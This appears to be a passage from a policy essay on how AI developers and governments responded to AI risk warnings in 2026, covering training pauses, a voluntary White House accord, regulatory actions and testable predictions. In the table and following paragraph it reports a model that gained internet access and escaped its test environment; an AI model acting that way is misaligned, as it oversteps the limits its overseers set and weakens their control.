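Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI with electricity and the internet. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want institutions that can withstand misuse and accidents, rather than a society that depends on keeping such models scarce or making each one behave well. They call this resilience the most neglected defence.

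The cybercrime record supports that advice, since offline backups and calls to known numbers still work when attackers use AI. It is less reassuring about how much time organizations' slowness will allow for preparation, because they can adopt a useful tool quickly even if they are slow to protect themselves from it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can guard against the risks.

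In an update of 10 November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would probably come in 2027. They mean a period in which AI does AI research so well that each generation of models speeds up the next. If they are right, even a rule made quickly would come too late. Britain took ten months to put its refund rule into effect after settling the policy, and it had already counted losses for years.

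The disagreement is largely about what kind of work AI can do without people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the project's original model relied on measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Kapoor and colleagues object that most such measurements use tasks whose success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the trial with newer models, which could settle part of the question within a year or two.

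Government officials also have trouble acting on the forecasts because the dates can change faster than a ministry can rewrite a bill. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had hardly changed, but in November it moved them much closer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of legislators to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

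Amodei also defends his own waiting. He thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That is a sound reason to wait on research, since waiting brought better evidence, but it doesn't excuse weak security, which laboratories could have improved in 2022 without learning anything new about AI.

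### What developers and governments did in 2026

| When | Who acted | What came before | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model might be a dangerously good hacker | Paused some training and moved resources to safety |
| September | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |
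| September | The White House and six companies | A run of safety failures | Signed a voluntary accord |
| October | US Federal Trade Commission | Safety incidents | Confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to Amodei | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause came within weeks of its own incident, much as 23andMe acted within weeks of discovering its breach. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the pause as a response to a model that had escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes it to preliminary evidence that the next model might reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had defined that level in advance, which leaves tired or hurried people less to decide. Ireland's health service,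 by contrast, had no procedure for its alerts in 2021.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January is the best evidence against the prediction that organizations will respond late to warnings about AI. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and limits on speed, and presents the company's own steps as a start. Amodei denied that an incident caused the delay, but two months earlier he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Anthropic therefore acted partly in response to another company's misfortune, which few companies did after reading about business email compromise.

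The delay may not achieve much alone. Other developers carry on in the meantime, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research does too.

Anthropic has also begun working with the outside evaluators it promised, which adds the checking that England's health service lacked before WannaCry. But this arrangement is voluntary, as NHS Digital's inspections were, and a developer with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer.

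The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" but is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu, and his adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

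International cooperation was just as limited. The White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

American officials acted faster where they already had the power to do so. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had used an existing power to demand documents on safety incidents. The US government also temporarily suspended access to two Anthropic models under export-control rules. New York's attorney general had similarly used existing law to make companies take credential stuffing seriously.

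Two laws suggest that governments don't always wait for a disaster before acting. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and in September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both came before the attack on Hugging Face. However, Parekh reports that Europe was rethinking its act by September 2026, and he describes governments generally as "debating, drafting and waiting".

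### Four expectations that events could refute

If responses to other warnings about AI follow the pattern of the three cybercrimes, the following should happen. The thresholds are rough but specific enough to check.

1. **New American law will wait for a large loss.** Before the end of 2028, Congress will not force AI developers to admit outside evaluators unless an AI system has first caused deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials will rely on existing powers until then. A law passed without such a loss would refute this, and would suggest that warnings which reach senators directly work better than notices to IT departments did.
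2. **Voluntary pauses will stay short.** No leading developer will choose to delay training its next model by more than three months before the end of 2027. A longer delay, with rivals still running, would show that competition is a weaker pressure than it seems.
3. **The capability will spread before the repairs do.** A downloadable model will match the one Anthropic restricted in April 2026 at building exploits before maintainers have patched half of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November. They had patched 12% by then. This is the least certain of the four, because AI may soon write and test most of the patches.
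4. **Ordinary organizations will prepare slowly unless someone requires it.** In 2026, 39% of the leaders PwC asked had fully formal plans for operating through an attack or recovering from one. If PwC repeats the question in 2028, the figure will still be below 60%, except where an insurer or regulator has begun to demand such plans. A larger rise without any such demand would mean that the warnings alone had persuaded people, which seldom happened with ransomware.
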